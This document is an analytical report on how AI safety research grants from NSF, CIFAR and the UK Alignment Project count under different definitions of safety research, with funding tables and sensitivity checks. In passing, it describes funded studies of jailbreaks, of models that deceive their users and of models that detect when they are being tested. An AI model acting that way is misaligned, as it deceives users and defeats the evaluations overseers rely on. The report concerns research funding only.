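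Very rare failures are hard to measure with ordinary testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million. A company that tests it on 10,000 questions has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If it sees none, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or 300 times the true rate. If people then ask the model 100 million questions a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers. Amii, the Alberta institute where Jiang is a fellow, says the project will use statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events (Amii, 2026).

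The award passes under the 2025 Consensus because Song and colleagues call for "technical methods for quantitative risk assessment tailored to AI systems", partly to reduce the need for large safety margins. The 2026 edition no longer has a separate section on the science of measurement, but the project fits its section on evaluating systems, where Bengio and colleagues include benchmarks that close the gap between a system's reliability in tests and in real use. The award also passes under both editions of the Report because they cover the testing of general-purpose models. A careful coder would probably accept it under all four rules.

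The award also passes the broad NIST reading, as research on reliability and security. The narrow reading is harder to apply. The abstract mentions jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), evasion of policies and "subtle safety violations", but it doesn't say what harm would follow. A jailbreak might produce an obscene poem or instructions for making a nerve agent, and only the instructions would endanger lives. The coding is therefore "unclear". A second coder could reasonably pass the award, arguing that nobody needs to measure one-in-a-million failures unless some of them are serious.

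### The totals

The two Canadian amounts need converting to US dollars. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gave £15 million as US$20 million when the Alignment Project began in July 2025. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* gave C$1.8 million for what appears to be the project's £1 million limit on a single grant. These figures imply that a Canadian dollar was then worth about US$0.74. Both conversions are rounded, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.78, but this would change neither award by more than about $7,000.

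| Award | US dollars | NIST narrow | NIST broad | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation around people | $652,065 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Attacks on vehicles (Notre Dame) | $594,777 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Face recognition (Michigan State) | $331,698 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Seizure treatment (Duke) | $625,000 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
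| Memorised private data (CIFAR) | $74,000 | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Rare failures (CIFAR) | $122,000 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total, millions** | **$2.40** | **$1.25–1.37** | **$2.40** | **$0.12–0.20** | **$0.12** | **$0.12** | **$0.12** |

The largest total, about 20 times the smallest, comes from the broad NIST reading. Every award qualifies under that reading, so the analyst can't use it to identify which awards are safety research.

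No award definitely qualifies under both the narrow NIST reading and the Consensus. The two vehicle awards qualify under the narrow reading but not under the Consensus, and the one award that qualifies under the Consensus is unclear under the narrow reading. The two rules select different research, so the Consensus is not just a stricter version of NIST's "safe", as the totals alone might suggest. The narrow reading covers physical danger and other serious harm from any AI system, while the Consensus covers a wider range of harms but includes only work on one class of AI system.

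The amounts on Amazon's page may not all be calculated the same way. Amazon partly funds Fairness in AI, and NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the award budgets on NSF's site show only NSF's share. Eleven of the 13 awards add up to $5.1 million, and none is larger than $625,000, yet Amazon's page gives the total for the whole group as up to $9.5 million, so some of the figures probably leave out Amazon's money. An analyst totalling public spending would want only NSF's share, and should check each award in NSF's database.

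The rule for splitting mixed grants doesn't affect these totals, because each of the six descriptions has one main line of work. It would have affected another recent award, $650,000 from NSF to the University of California, Irvine for AI systems that drive cars and deliver insulin. The project is meant to make these systems operate safely, run efficiently on small devices and make decisions that people can follow. If the three aims get equal shares, two-thirds of the money ($433,000) would count under the broad NIST reading and one-third ($217,000) under the narrow one. A coder who called safety the main aim would count all $650,000 under both.

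### The decision that moves the most money

Requiring the AI system to be general-purpose changes the totals more than any other decision. Without that requirement, all four NSF awards would qualify under the 2025 Report, because it covers safety failures, attacks, bias and interpretability. All but the face recognition award would qualify under the 2026 Report and both editions of the Consensus.

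| Change of rule | Money added |
| --- | --- |
| Drop the general-purpose requirement from the 2025 Report | At least $2.20 million |
| Drop it from the 2026 Report or either edition of the Consensus | $1.87 million |
| Admit "narrow, possible transfer" awards under the 2025 Consensus | $1.25 million |
| Use the broad NIST reading instead of the narrow one | $1.03–1.15 million |
| Use the 2025 Report instead of the 2026 edition | Up to $74,000 |
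| Use the 2025 Consensus instead of the 2026 edition | Nothing |

The third row depends on how the analyst interprets "primarily" in the 2025 Consensus. A generous interpretation would add the two vehicle awards to that edition's total, raising it from $122,000 to $1.37 million. The 2026 edition excludes self-driving cars, so an analyst who switched editions would then record a 91% fall even though funding had not changed. The codebook avoids this by applying the same exception for narrow systems to both editions.

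Changing the edition of the Report has little effect on these six awards, even though the 2026 edition dropped the chapters on fairness and privacy. Michigan State's face recognition award fails the scope test before the coder reaches the question of bias. If the team had worked on a general vision-language model instead, its $331,698 would have counted under the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. The edition matters more in a set of grants where more teams use general-purpose models.

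An analyst with little time should first find out what kind of system each large grant studies. The system in the Duke award, for example, consists of matching and decision trees for seizure patients, and that fact alone determines the result under four of the six rules. Deciding whether interpretability prevents danger would affect only the narrow NIST total.

### Coding whole programmes

Coding whole programmes would be much quicker than coding individual awards. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme seems a good candidate because safety is in its name and purpose. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* says that safety takes more than better accuracy, efficiency and scalability, and asks for systems robust to extreme events and for monitoring of unsafe behaviour. That is close to the codebook's distinction between making errors rarer and predicting or containing them.

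In June 2024, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects under the programme. A Harvard team will work on mathematical guarantees for generative AI such as ChatGPT. Another project, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, will check the safety of AI that generates sequences, which probably includes language models. Four projects concern narrow systems such as self-driving cars, home robots and power grids. The summaries of the other five describe methods, often for reinforcement learning, but don't identify a particular system clearly enough to code.

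If each of the 11 projects received the same amount, about $991,000, then between $2.0 million (the two on generated output) and $6.9 million (those two plus the five unclear ones) would count as safety research under the 2026 Consensus. The full $10.9 million would count under the broad NIST reading. NSF's announcement doesn't give amounts for each project, so the real range could be different. Part of the money came from two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and doesn't belong in a total of public spending.

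Longer abstracts can narrow the range. The announcement says that one project will assess the safety of "learning-enabled autonomous systems", which could describe many kinds of system. The full abstract of *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* mentions collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, so the coder can place the project among the four narrow ones.

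The Alignment Project is more uniform, since it exists to keep advanced AI under human control. Most of its grants would probably pass under the Consensus, but some descriptions would still be hard to code. Two of the four Canadian projects, which all receive the same amount, pass as easily as Jiang's. One will look for guarantees against misbehaviour when several AI agents work together, and the other will test whether further training can correct a model that has begun to deceive its users.

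The fourth project will generate artificial data from high-energy physics so that researchers can test theories about how AI learns and scales. Brooks mentions no safety problem that this would solve. Better theories of learning might make AI more predictable, but they might equally help companies train more powerful models. A coder who trusted the programme would count C$660,000 for the four projects, while one who relied on the descriptions would report a range of C$495,000 to C$660,000.

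UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a similar case, in which Stanford physicists are developing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to steer a model towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. The grant passes because predictability is a stated aim, but it should carry the tag "also advances capability".

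The same page describes a project by economists at Yale and MIT that will design "rules of the game" for deployed AI systems. The project is easier to place in the 2026 Consensus, which has a section on institutions for AI agents, than in the 2025 edition, where a coder would have only one paragraph about society's resilience to rely on.

Some of the programme's grants are as clear as Jiang's. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, has two years of funding from the British government to study models that can detect when someone is testing them. The 2026 Consensus calls for evaluations that still work on such models. The institute says the grant will pay for five full-time researchers but doesn't give the amount, so an analyst could code the project but not include it in a funding total.

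Private money is an even larger issue in this programme than in NSF's. The Alignment Project had raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, by the time it announced its first 60 grants. Its other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds. Counting the whole £27 million as British public spending would overstate that spending considerably. Adding CIFAR's awards could also count the same money twice, since CIFAR belongs to the coalition behind the project.

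### Why six awards can't estimate national spending

The six awards were each chosen to test a different boundary, so they don't represent any country's research. Four of the six fund work on narrow systems, but this doesn't show that two-thirds of trustworthy-AI grants do. Estimating national spending would require a random sample of grants, with the largest ones coded in full.

The ratio of 20 is especially sensitive to award size because the smallest total is a single C$165,000 award. If CIFAR extends that award for a second year, the ratio falls to about 10. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the programme's grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. With the coding unchanged, replacing the Canadian award with a £50,000 grant would raise the ratio to about 35, and replacing it with a £1 million grant would lower the ratio to 2.7.

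The awards also differ in length. NSF made the two vehicle awards under its CAREER scheme for young academics, which normally pays out over five years, while CIFAR's figures are for one year. Spread over five years, the navigation award comes to about $130,000 a year, close to the $122,000 for the project on rare failures. These two awards would therefore look nearly equal in a series of annual spending, although one looks five times as large in the table.

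How an analyst codes one large programme could also affect a British total more than hundreds of decisions about smaller grants. Transformer puts the budget of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, at £59 million (US$79 million), about 33 times the six awards combined.
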